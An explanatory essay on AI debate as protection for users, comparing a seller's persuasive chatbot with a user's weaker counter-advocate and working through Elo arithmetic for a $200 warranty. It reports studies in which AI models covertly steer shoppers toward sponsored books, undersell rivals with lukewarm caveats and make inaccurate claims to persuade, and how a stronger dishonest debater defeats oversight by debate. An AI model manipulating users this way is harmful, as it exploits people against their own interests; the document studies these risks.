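# Unequal AI advocates: when the seller's AI argues better than the user's

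## Why give users two opposing AI advocates, and where does equality come in?

In artificial intelligence (AI) debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less about it than either system picks an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems whose work people cannot check directly.

Debate has since attracted interest as a way to protect ordinary users. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can be persuasive, and sellers, platforms and political campaigns have obvious reasons to use them. In the shopping experiments of *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), with 2,012 participants, chatbots steered people toward sponsored products, largely without their noticing. An AI that argues for one side is called an advocate. A second AI, the counter-advocate,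 could argue against the seller, platform or campaign on the user's behalf, leaving the user to decide as the judge.

Most of the evidence that debate helps judges comes from debates between evenly matched AIs, usually two copies of the same model. A shopper's chatbot and a retailer's chatbot may differ greatly in ability.

### How a debate runs

In its simplest form the procedure has five steps:

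1. Both AI systems see a question.
2. Each system states an answer.
3. The two take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. One system wins and the other loses, so each gains by exposing the weak points in the other's case.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller might have known nothing about passports, and does not have to hear every argument about beaches and temperatures. The debaters follow a single line of argument to a point the traveller can judge.

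The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as a hypothesis for experiments to test. A liar has to keep a false claim consistent with everything else the judge can learn, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. Suppose the debaters can see a photograph of a cat and the judge cannot. Alice points to a small rectangle and says it contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the animal is a dog, has to say the green patch is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob then has to make up another explanation, and in the end Alice can reveal one pixel that contradicts him.

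Irving and colleagues ran a small version of this with handwritten digits and a computer program as judge. The judge identified a digit correctly 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. When two debaters argued for different digits and took turns revealing pixels, the judge sided with the honest debater on 88.9% of the images. That fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater could change its answer during the game instead of having to name a false digit in advance. Both debaters used the same search method with the same amount of computation.

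The pixels matter as much as the arguing because neither debater could fake them. They are verifiable evidence, meaning the judge can check them without trusting the advocate who presents them. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody reveals the coin.

### Why the two sides are equals

The 2018 proposal explicitly requires the debaters to be roughly matched in strength. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies he cannot refute. Bob can protect the judge from a flawed argument only if he finds the flaw and can explain it.

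A developer can easily meet this condition by running the same model twice and having it argue against itself, which is called self-play. Programs that learned Go and chess this way reached superhuman strength, partly because the opponent improves at the same rate as the player. Each copy is as capable of spotting a trick as the other is of devising it.

Equality also affects what a judge can infer from the result. Irving and colleagues compare a debate to a game of Go between two strong players, where the result gives a spectator evidence about whether the opening move was good, even if the spectator could not have evaluated the move alone. A game between a professional and a beginner doesn't provide that evidence, because the professional will win from good and bad positions alike. Similarly, when two copies of the same AI debate, the main remaining difference between the sides is that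 one has the better answer, but when the advocates are unequal, the judge cannot tell from the outcome whether the answer or the advocate was better. Later theoretical work has examined whether an honest debater can still win with fewer resources than a dishonest one.

Even identical copies can be unequal, because one speaks first. Irving and colleagues suggest having both debaters write their statements at the same time, or running the debate twice and reversing the order the second time.

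### From training to advice, and how researchers measure success

In the original scheme, the user doesn't have to watch a debate, because the AIs argue during training and the finished system can state its answer directly. But *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the scheme as a way to receive advice safely from highly capable AI. Experiments with human judges test something close to this, since a person reads two opposing cases and chooses between them.

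To test whether a second advocate helps, researchers need to compare debate with a single advocate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a baseline called consultancy, in which the judge questions one expert who has a 50% chance of having to argue for the wrong answer. The experts were people, mostly from a university debate team, who had read a short story that the judge could not see. Judges answered correctly 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy. The same team found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, did the arguing.

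Under the 50% rule, a judge who always sides with the consultant will be right exactly half the time, so any accuracy above 50% reflects the judge's ability to tell good cases from bad ones. A shopper alone with a retailer's chatbot is in a similar position, except that the chatbot's side isn't chosen at random.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of reading task with AI debaters, and their definitions show where equality enters the results. Judge accuracy is the share of cases in which the judge picks the correct answer. For a debater D and a judge J, Khan and colleagues define it as

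accuracy(D, J) = accuracy(D, D, J),

which means that they measure it in matches where D argues against a copy of D. They also ran cross-play, in which different debaters argue against each other, but they used those matches to rank the debaters by persuasiveness. Their best-known figure, 88% accuracy for human judges after a debate against 78% after a consultancy, therefore describes debates between equals. It does not tell a shopper what to expect when the retailer has the better debater.

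Recent work keeps the same design. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments before non-expert judges. The judges often began with a mistaken belief, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy brought no improvement. Even after debate, more than four in ten judgments were wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which concerned factual claims about COVID-19, human judges were 70.1% accurate after debate.

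Other results suggest that a matched opponent is not enough. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people debates about detective stories in which one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both AIs had the same evidence. Rewriting one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for instance by adding jargon or length, moved verdicts toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. Speaking order also mattered. Participants were right 63% of the time when the AI accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In a shop, the retailer's AI would normally speak first. Liu and colleagues conclude that showing users competing arguments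 would not necessarily reduce the risk of persuasion.

### From the laboratory to the market

In a laboratory, one developer runs both advocates and gives them the same documents and word limit. Nothing ensures that the two are equal in a market, where the retailer pays for one and the user has to find the other.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, distinguish a representative, who acts for one party as a lawyer should, from a go-between, who moves between the parties as a matchmaker does. They expect the large platforms to offer go-between agents that serve the platforms' own interests, and they argue for agents that users control. Their "agent advocates" would search, shop and book for the user. A counter-advocate has the narrower job of arguing against the seller's proposals.

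The incentives also change when a retailer supplies one of the advocates. Irving and colleagues let both debaters choose their answers, and even agree, so neither is rewarded for defending a particular falsehood. They hoped that debaters would win by uncovering subtle points and not by "misleading salesmanship". A retailer deploys its advocate to make sales, so the advocate argues for buying regardless of the facts about the product.

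The capability gap is the difference between two advocates' ability to persuade the same judge. It can come from four sources, and a user who removes one may still face the others.

The most familiar source of inequality between the advocates is a better model. A retailer may pay for the newest system while the user relies on a free one. This is also the easiest source for a user to remove, at least where both sides can buy access to the same model.

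Post-training, the further training of a finished language model for some purpose, can affect persuasiveness more than the quality of the underlying model does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used it to make a small open model as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) reports that a sales agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations converted 21.6% more of the visitors who engaged with it than a frontier model did in the same chat window. That figure comes from the vendor's own trial. If it holds up, a shopper with a frontier chatbot could still have the less persuasive AI, whether the chatbot is arguing for a product or criticizing a sales agent's pitch.

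An advocate with private information can say things that the other side cannot check. Debate experiments usually give both debaters the same information and withhold it from the judge, for example by letting only the debaters read a story. A retailer's advocate may also know things that the counter-advocate doesn't, such as how often a product fails or how often the firm refuses a claim. Platforms also have information about the user from past searches and purchases. Personal details added less than one percentage point to persuasion in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but those experiments concerned political opinions, and a shopper's budget may be more useful to a persuader than a voter's age.

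Even when both sides have the same model and the same facts, one may have more money for computation and testing. Khan and colleagues made a debater more persuasive by generating up to 16 arguments and using another model to select the best one. Anyone willing to pay for the discarded arguments can do this. Testing is harder for the user to match, because the user buys the product only once. Tannenbaum's trial randomised 14.8 million visitors across 100 websites, and a retailer with that much traffic can learn which sentence sells.

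### A warranty for $200

Suppose a customer is buying a washing machine online. The retailer's AI offers a five-year warranty for $200, and the customer's counter-advocate argues against buying it. The customer reads both and decides. The figures here are invented. Let there be a 12% chance that the machine needs one covered repair in the five years, and let that repair cost $500. The expected payout, the average over many such customers, is

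0.12 × $500 = $60.

The warranty therefore costs $140 more than it returns on average. If a customer cares only about money and could easily pay for the repair, the correct answer is not to buy, and the judge is right if she declines.

Being right in this sense depends on the facts at the time of purchase, not on luck. Out of 100 buyers, 12 will have a breakdown and receive $500 for their $200. They may feel that they chose well, but buying the warranty was still a poor decision given those facts. The counter-advocate's role doesn't make it right either. If the same warranty cost $40, the retailer's AI would be right and the counter-advocate would be arguing the customer out of a good deal.

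The two advocates can argue at length over the 12%, but the retailer has the repair records, and the counter-advocate may have only general figures for washing machines. Unless those records are disclosed, the customer can learn little from the debate about whether the 12% is right, much as if the advocates were arguing over how an unseen coin had landed.

Not every customer cares only about the average. Someone who could not find $500 in a bad month might reasonably pay an extra $140 for certainty, so her choice can't be scored as a mistake. Accuracy can still be measured by whether she ends the conversation knowing that the expected payout is $60 and which faults the warranty excludes. Many purchases and most votes also involve both facts and preferences. A campaign's AI may be wrong about how much revenue a tax would raise, but whether the rich should pay more of it is a question of values.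 Similarly, the traveller choosing between Alaska and Bali could be mistaken about the passport, but neither debater could prove a preference for warm beaches wrong. In debate experiments on such subjective questions, the judge's existing views also affect the results. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that these views played a significant role even when the judges were language models.

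## How strong are the persuaders that sellers, platforms and campaigns can field?

In the warranty example, the retailer's AI has to persuade a customer who is also hearing from a counter-advocate. Researchers have mostly measured the simpler case of how far a single AI can move people when nobody argues back. Those measurements give a rough idea of how persuasive an opponent a counter-advocate would face, and of whether a seller gains more from a better model or from better training and instructions.

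### An AI bookseller

The experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* most closely resemble real shopping. Early in 2026, Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro asked regular e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The participants believed they would receive the book they chose. Software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

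One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked to an AI that showed them a few books at a time:

- With chat placement, the AI listed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally.
- With active persuasion, the AI had instructions to steer people toward sponsored books.
- The labelled version kept those instructions but added a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" tag on each promoted book.
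- The covert version had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Active persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
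| Covert persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Replacing the search page with a chat made little difference by itself. Instructing the AI to persuade raised the share of sponsored choices by 34.4 percentage points compared with a chat without that instruction. Adding labels and a warning lowered the share by only 5.7 points, which could be due to chance.

The researchers measured detection by asking participants whether they had noticed any promotion and which books the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the named books that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed nothing scored zero. Under active persuasion, only 22.3% of participants noticed any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books the AI was promoting.

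Participants could also give up their book for $1. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept it, with no significant differences between groups, and Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the AI had produced real conviction. People who had merely given in to pressure would presumably have taken the dollar. But more than 60% of every group did take it, although books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, so many participants can't have cared much about their choice. When participants decided again after the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share keeping their book fell by about five points in the persuasion groups, which means that roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds.

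The software picked the sponsored books at random, so the experiment shows that the AI could steer people's choices regardless of merit. It doesn't show that anyone chose wrongly, because taste in books has no correct answer. A real advertiser would match products to customers, which might make both the persuasion more effective and the recommendations better. People may also think harder about a $200 warranty than about a cheap e-book.

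A counter-advocate would need to account for how the AI persuaded people. Salvi and colleagues compared how the AI described sponsored and unsponsored books within the same conversation. Under active persuasion, caveats and warnings were 55 points more common for the unsponsored books, and perfunctory descriptions were 42 points more common. Both were the strongest predictors of someone choosing a sponsored book, but the researchers did not vary them experimentally, so they can't be sure that either caused the choice. Demonstrably false praise was rare, and only 3 points more common for sponsored books.

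Debate is supposed to work because an opponent can expose a lie, but a bookseller's AI can undersell a good book without lying, just by sounding lukewarm about it. An opposing AI would have to argue for the neglected books itself, so it would need to know the catalogue.

### Does a better model sell more?

Salvi and colleagues randomly assigned each chat to one of five of the most capable models of the time: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. They found no significant difference between any two of them in any condition. Anyone can download the DeepSeek and Qwen models. If these sell as well as the best commercial systems, a user should be able to find a model that matches the retailer's.

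The result is limited evidence that the models sell equally well. Each model talked to only about 80 people per condition, so the difference between two models has a margin of error of around 15 percentage points. One model could have outsold another by ten points without the experiment detecting it. All five were also leading models, so the comparison does not cover shoppers who rely on much older or smaller ones.

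An earlier experiment, *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), did include a weaker model. In it, 179 people did tasks such as planning meals and drafting cover letters with a chatbot, built for the study, that could work brand names into its answers. Some got GPT-4o and others the older GPT-3.5. For each model, one group saw no advertising, one saw unlabelled advertising and one saw advertising with a "Sponsored" link beneath it.

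Participants who got unlabelled advertising from GPT-4o rated the chatbot more credible, helpful and convincing than any other group did, and its answers influenced them the most. Each group had only about 30 people, and the measure of influence relied partly on their own accounts, so this is only modest support for the idea that the stronger model persuades better. The labels did little here too. About half of the people shown labels said they hadn't noticed the link, and only a handful clicked on it.

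Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade a smaller model's answers to a standard set of test questions, written with and without the advertising instructions. The answers written with the instructions scored lower in every category. The test questions differed from the participants' tasks, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an AI reader might detect a loss of quality that people miss.

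The 2025 political experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues offer much more data on model size. Almost 77,000 people in the UK stated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models that argued for it, and then stated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between these people and a control group who had no such conversation. Across all the models, the estimated gain from a larger model followed the formula

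gain in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(C₁ / C₂),

where C₁ and C₂ are the amounts of computation that went into training the larger and the smaller model. Ten times the computation therefore bought about 1.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues put the effect of a frontier model of that time at 10.6 points, so the improvement is about 15%.

The relationship was clearest among open models that the researchers had post-trained identically, and it disappeared among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, and the newer one also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are both probably much larger. By the formula above, gaining 3.5 points from size alone would take about 160 times as much computation.

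General capability therefore seems to affect persuasiveness when the difference between models is large, as between a small open model and a leading commercial one, but it is a poor guide to which of the leading models will persuade best.

### Training a model to persuade

Sellers can also train specifically for persuasion. The method that worked best in the 2025 experiments relied on a reward model, a second AI that predicts how persuasive a message will be:

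1. The researchers collected 56,283 persuasive conversations and recorded how far each had changed the other person's opinion.
2. They trained the reward model to predict that change from the conversation so far.
3. At each turn of a new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies.
4. The reward model scored the replies, and the person saw only the one with the highest score.

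Using a reward model to choose among candidate replies added 2.32 points to open models' baseline of 7.3. It raised the small open model from about 6 points to about 9, enough to catch up with the large commercial one. Frontier models gained only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike. Simply training a model to imitate 9,270 successful conversations had no significant effect.

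The method helped most where the model was least persuasive to begin with, which is good news for the weaker side. But the method needs data that a retailer gathers with every sale and a single user lacks. A firm that supplied counter-advocates to many users might be able to collect it.

Instructions to a model are easy to copy. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight sets. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing (recasting an argument in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (getting people to talk about their experiences) have a good reputation in political psychology, but both did worse than the simple request.

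The evidence on personalisation is less consistent. In the political experiments, personalisation added only 0.43 points to a baseline of 8.5. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. In the bookshop experiment, though, participants chose sponsored books more often when the AI tied those books to their stated tastes.

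### More claims, and more false ones

Factual claims account for much of the persuasion in these experiments. In the 2025 data, Hackenburg and colleagues found that models and instructions that produced more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The claims also became less reliable. Across the study, 81% of them were accurate, according to an automated check that the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training, instructions and personal data would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. An AI with this combination would make about 22 checkable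 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate.

False claims do not seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A model pushed to produce many facts probably makes false claims because it runs out of accurate ones.

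At those rates, the most persuasive configuration would make six or seven false claims in each conversation, and a counter-advocate could benefit by refuting them. The judge would still have to listen to the refutations, and refuting a false claim usually takes longer than making it.

### AI against skilled people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with people who are good at persuasion. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Three concerned British policy questions and measured opinions on the same kind of 0 to 100 scale.

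The human persuaders came from several groups. Ordinary people recruited online provided a baseline. The researchers also ran a tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the best tenth. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters helped pick the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

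| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

(The AI's own effect varied a little between the comparisons, so the two columns don't add up to the same total in every row.)

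For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back and spent eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and used more facts, but their improvement of about one point was not statistically significant.

However, the AI no longer did better than the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and message length. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Under the limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

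Debate experiments give both sides the same word limit, which should remove much of this advantage, but a retailer's chat window has no such limit. If one side's AI can fill the screen with claims and the other side's has room for only a paragraph, the two are unequal even if they run on the same model.

People were also bad at telling which claims were true. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. A counter-advocate that points out false claims could help people who can't detect them alone, provided that they believe it.

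In the fourth experiment, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about Save the Children. Canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 for the same charity, but text chat may not suit people who are used to talking. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 because it had consistently performed best in the earlier experiments. That is a reason to doubt that frontier models are all equally persuasive, even though the bookshop results suggest they are.

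Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. This would help a voter who had the conversation in spring and votes in autumn. It would help a shopper much less, because she buys within minutes and may find the warranty hard to cancel if she changes her mind.

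### Persuading voters

Most of the opinions in these studies were about policies that people may not have thought about closely. An election between well-known candidates is harder to influence. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested this around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland.

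More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research by Vargiu and Nai (2025), reports that support for the AI's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The AI had more success with people who opposed its candidate than with people who already leaned that way, and about a third of the effect remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. The comparison is only approximate, because a point on a support scale is not equivalent to a percentage point of votes.

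In Massachusetts, a conversation about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs moved opinions by more than ten points. Voters had probably heard far less about psychedelics than about Trump. The AI's lead over human persuaders in the 2026 experiments was also larger among people who knew less about the issue. A counter-advocate might therefore be most useful on obscure questions, such as local ballot measures or the exclusions in a warranty.

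Lin and colleagues instructed the models to stick to facts, and most of the models' claims were accurate. But in all three countries, the models that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. Two advocates built from the same model may therefore be unequal because they defend different positions.

Companies that supply the models could create such differences deliberately. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper that even if both sides of a contest can get the best systems, developers can influence the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A platform that supplied both the seller's advocate and the user's would have similar power over a sale.

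### From one persuader to two

In nearly all of these experiments, the persuader had no opponent. Participants in the bookshop experiment were told not to use other AI tools or search the web. That made sense for measuring the seller's influence, but it means 61.2% is the result for customers who hear only the seller. Vargiu and Nai raise a similar concern about campaigns, since real voters hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them. The voters in these experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), whereas a shopper may mistake a sales pitch for neutral advice.

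The participants had also agreed to take part for pay. The 2026 policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people would spend that long with a campaign's chatbot. Shoppers may be more willing to talk, because they came to the shop for help.

The 2025 results still give a rough estimate of the capability gap. The newer GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, and the small open model without special training moved them by about 6. If a retailer used GPT-4o and a shopper used the small model, the seller's advocate would be about twice as persuasive. Both figures come from political questions, and developers have since improved on both models.

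The difference between the two figures, about six points, is not a reliable estimate of how much closer the shopper will end up to the retailer's position, because the two effects may not simply add up when one person hears both advocates. A single good rebuttal might undo several of the seller's claims, in which case even a weak advocate for the shopper would help a great deal. Alternatively, a shopper who faces several dozen claims from each side might give up and go with whichever advocate wrote more.

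## How does a gap between advocates change the chance that the judge is right?

To predict which of two unequal advocates will win over a customer, we need a common scale for their strength and a measure of how much it helps an advocate to argue for the right answer. The 2024 experiments by Khan and colleagues provide both. The models they tested (GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, two versions of Claude, and Mixtral) have long been superseded, so the method is now more useful than the specific numbers.

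### A story the judge cannot read

The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset built on long texts. Khan's team used science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens, or roughly 5,000 words, which the judges were unlikely to have read. Each debate offered the correct answer and the wrong answer that earlier readers had found most plausible. The team kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, but that fewer than half of the readers given 45 seconds with the story had.

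Only the debaters read the story. In each of three rounds, the two debaters wrote at the same time, up to 150 words each. A lone consultant could write up to 300 words per round, so the judge had the same amount to read in either case.

The debaters could also quote the story. A program marked quotes as verified if they matched the text exactly, and the judges were told to trust only verified quotes.

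| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A language model that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate restored much of the accuracy the judge lost by not reading it. Human judges did equally well whether or not they could question the debaters between rounds, which surprised the researchers.

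The quotes contributed much of this accuracy. In a separate test with language models in every role, accuracy fell when the debaters had to argue without quotes and rose above the normal level when they could quote but not argue. The rise suggests that free argument mainly helped the side with the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer is correct. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 said they mostly relied on the quotes.

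Hiding the story from the judge also mattered. When GPT-4 debated general questions before a GPT-4 judge with the same information, the judge usually did worse than a model answering directly. The figures in the table therefore apply to a judge who depends on the advocates for the facts, as the warranty customer does.

### Rating the debaters

The researchers compared debaters in a cross-play tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They created 20 debaters from four models by varying how much extra computation each one used. Some debaters wrote several drafts and had another model pick the most persuasive, and others revised their arguments after criticism. Each debater played four matches of 291 questions each, mostly against opponents of similar rank. The debaters argued every question twice, swapping answers the second time, so neither could win just by getting the easier side.

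The researchers then converted the results into Elo ratings, which come from chess. If debaters A and B have ratings E_A and E_B, then

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400)).

Each side's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the ratings. Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance, and a 400-point lead gives the stronger side a 91% chance.

Extra computation alone could greatly raise a debater's win rate. When GPT-3.5-Turbo debated itself, the side whose arguments were picked from 16 drafts won 77% of debates against the side with one draft. The same model picked the drafts and judged the debates, so the selection favored drafts that the judge would rate highly.

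The gap in win rates between two debaters also depends on the judge. In one matchup between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, the weaker debater, GPT-3.5-Turbo, won 18% of the time with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 25% with Claude 2.1 and 30% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Weaker judges were worse at telling good arguments from bad ones, so the weaker debater won more often and the judges were less accurate.

A single rating per debater can't show whether the truth helps. Khan and colleagues therefore gave each debater one rating for arguing the correct answer and another for arguing the incorrect answer. If E_C is the rating of the advocate with the correct answer and E_I is the rating of the advocate with the incorrect answer, then

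chance that the correct side wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_I − E_C)/400)).

The truth advantage is the difference between one debater's two ratings. When a debater faces a copy of itself, this is the only difference between the sides, so we can convert the judge's accuracy into a truth advantage. An accuracy of 76% corresponds to about 200 points, and the human judges' 88% to about 350. But people were right 60% of the time without hearing any arguments, so some of those 350 points reflect good guessing.

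The correct answer can have a rating advantage partly because of the position a model took before the debate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* uses the same formula but rates models separately when they argue for and against that position, and it finds that they argue better for it. A model that has read the story will usually have taken the correct answer as its position.

### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

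In the tournament, more persuasive debaters did better on both sides of a question, but they improved more when they had the correct answer. When each debater argued against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, judges were more accurate with the more persuasive debaters. Human judges were also less accurate with weaker debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo.

Consultancy had the opposite result. The judge became less accurate as lone consultants became more persuasive, because the extra drafts helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' ordinary training had already made them good at defending correct answers, so they had more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

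Making an AI more persuasive in this task is therefore safe if an equally improved opponent answers it, and harmful if nobody does. A user with a weak counter-advocate falls between these cases, and later work may not have covered that situation. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which uses the same reading task, also measures how accurately a judge decides between two identical debaters.

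The human judges' mistakes give some indication of what a weak counter-advocate might do. They chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, and the researchers read all 161 of these cases to find out why. A case could have several causes:

- In 67% of the mistaken debates, the correct side used its evidence badly. Often the story contained a quote that would have settled the question, and the debater never used it.
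- In 26%, the correct side did not respond properly to its opponent.
- In 26%, quotes could not easily demonstrate the correct answer.
- In 25%, the judge misread the debate or missed key evidence.

In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, by contrast, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who had reason to withhold it.

Errors in debate most often occurred because the correct answer was argued poorly, even though both debaters were copies of the same model. If the user's AI were weaker than the seller's, it would presumably miss decisive evidence more often, and the seller's AI would be better at exploiting the omission.

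Judges also stated how confident they were in each answer, from 5% to 95%. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and were right on 94% of those. Language-model judges were overconfident, but people judging debates tended to be underconfident. A shopper could likewise postpone a purchase whenever she isn't fairly sure. However, the debaters in this experiment were equals. A much stronger seller's AI could leave her both confident and wrong, which the experiment did not test.

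### What a stronger seller does to accuracy

The rating formula lets us calculate the effect of a gap. As a hypothetical example, suppose every advocate has a truth advantage of 200 points, and the customer's counter-advocate is rated 1,000 when it argues for the wrong answer and 1,200 when it argues for the right one. If the seller's AI has the same ratings, the customer is right 76% of the time, whichever side has the correct answer.

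Now suppose that the seller's AI is 400 points stronger, with ratings of 1,400 and 1,600. When the seller is right, its AI argues at 1,600 against a counter-advocate at 1,000, so the chance that the customer decides correctly is

1 / (1 + 10^((1,000 − 1,600)/400)) = 97%.

When the seller is wrong, the counter-advocate has the correct answer and argues at 1,200 against 1,400. The chance of a correct decision is then

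1 / (1 + 10^((1,400 − 1,200)/400)) = 24%.

| Seller's lead | Judge accuracy when the seller is right | Judge accuracy when the seller is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 200 points | 91% | 50% | 70% |
| 400 points | 97% | 24% | 60% |

The customer makes the wrong decision in about three out of four cases where the seller is wrong, and those are the cases in which she needs protection. You can't see this from the average of 60%, which looks mediocre but still better than guessing.

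The $200 warranty costs $140 more than it returns on average. With equal advocates, 24 out of 100 customers would buy it and lose a combined $3,360 on average. If the seller's AI were 400 points stronger, 76 would buy it and lose $10,640. If the warranty cost $40, it would be worth buying, and the stronger AI would do some good by raising the number of buyers from 76 to 97.

The average accuracy also depends on how often the seller is right, which the table assumes is half the time. If 80% of a shop's offers are worth taking, a 400-point lead gives an average accuracy of 82%, compared with 76% for equal advocates. Customers would accept three-quarters of the bad offers, yet the higher average would make the stronger sales AI look helpful. An evaluation of a counter-advocate therefore needs to report accuracy separately for cases where the seller is wrong.

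If the seller's lead is G points and the truth advantage is T, the customer's chance of being right when the seller is wrong is

1 / (1 + 10^((G − T)/400)).

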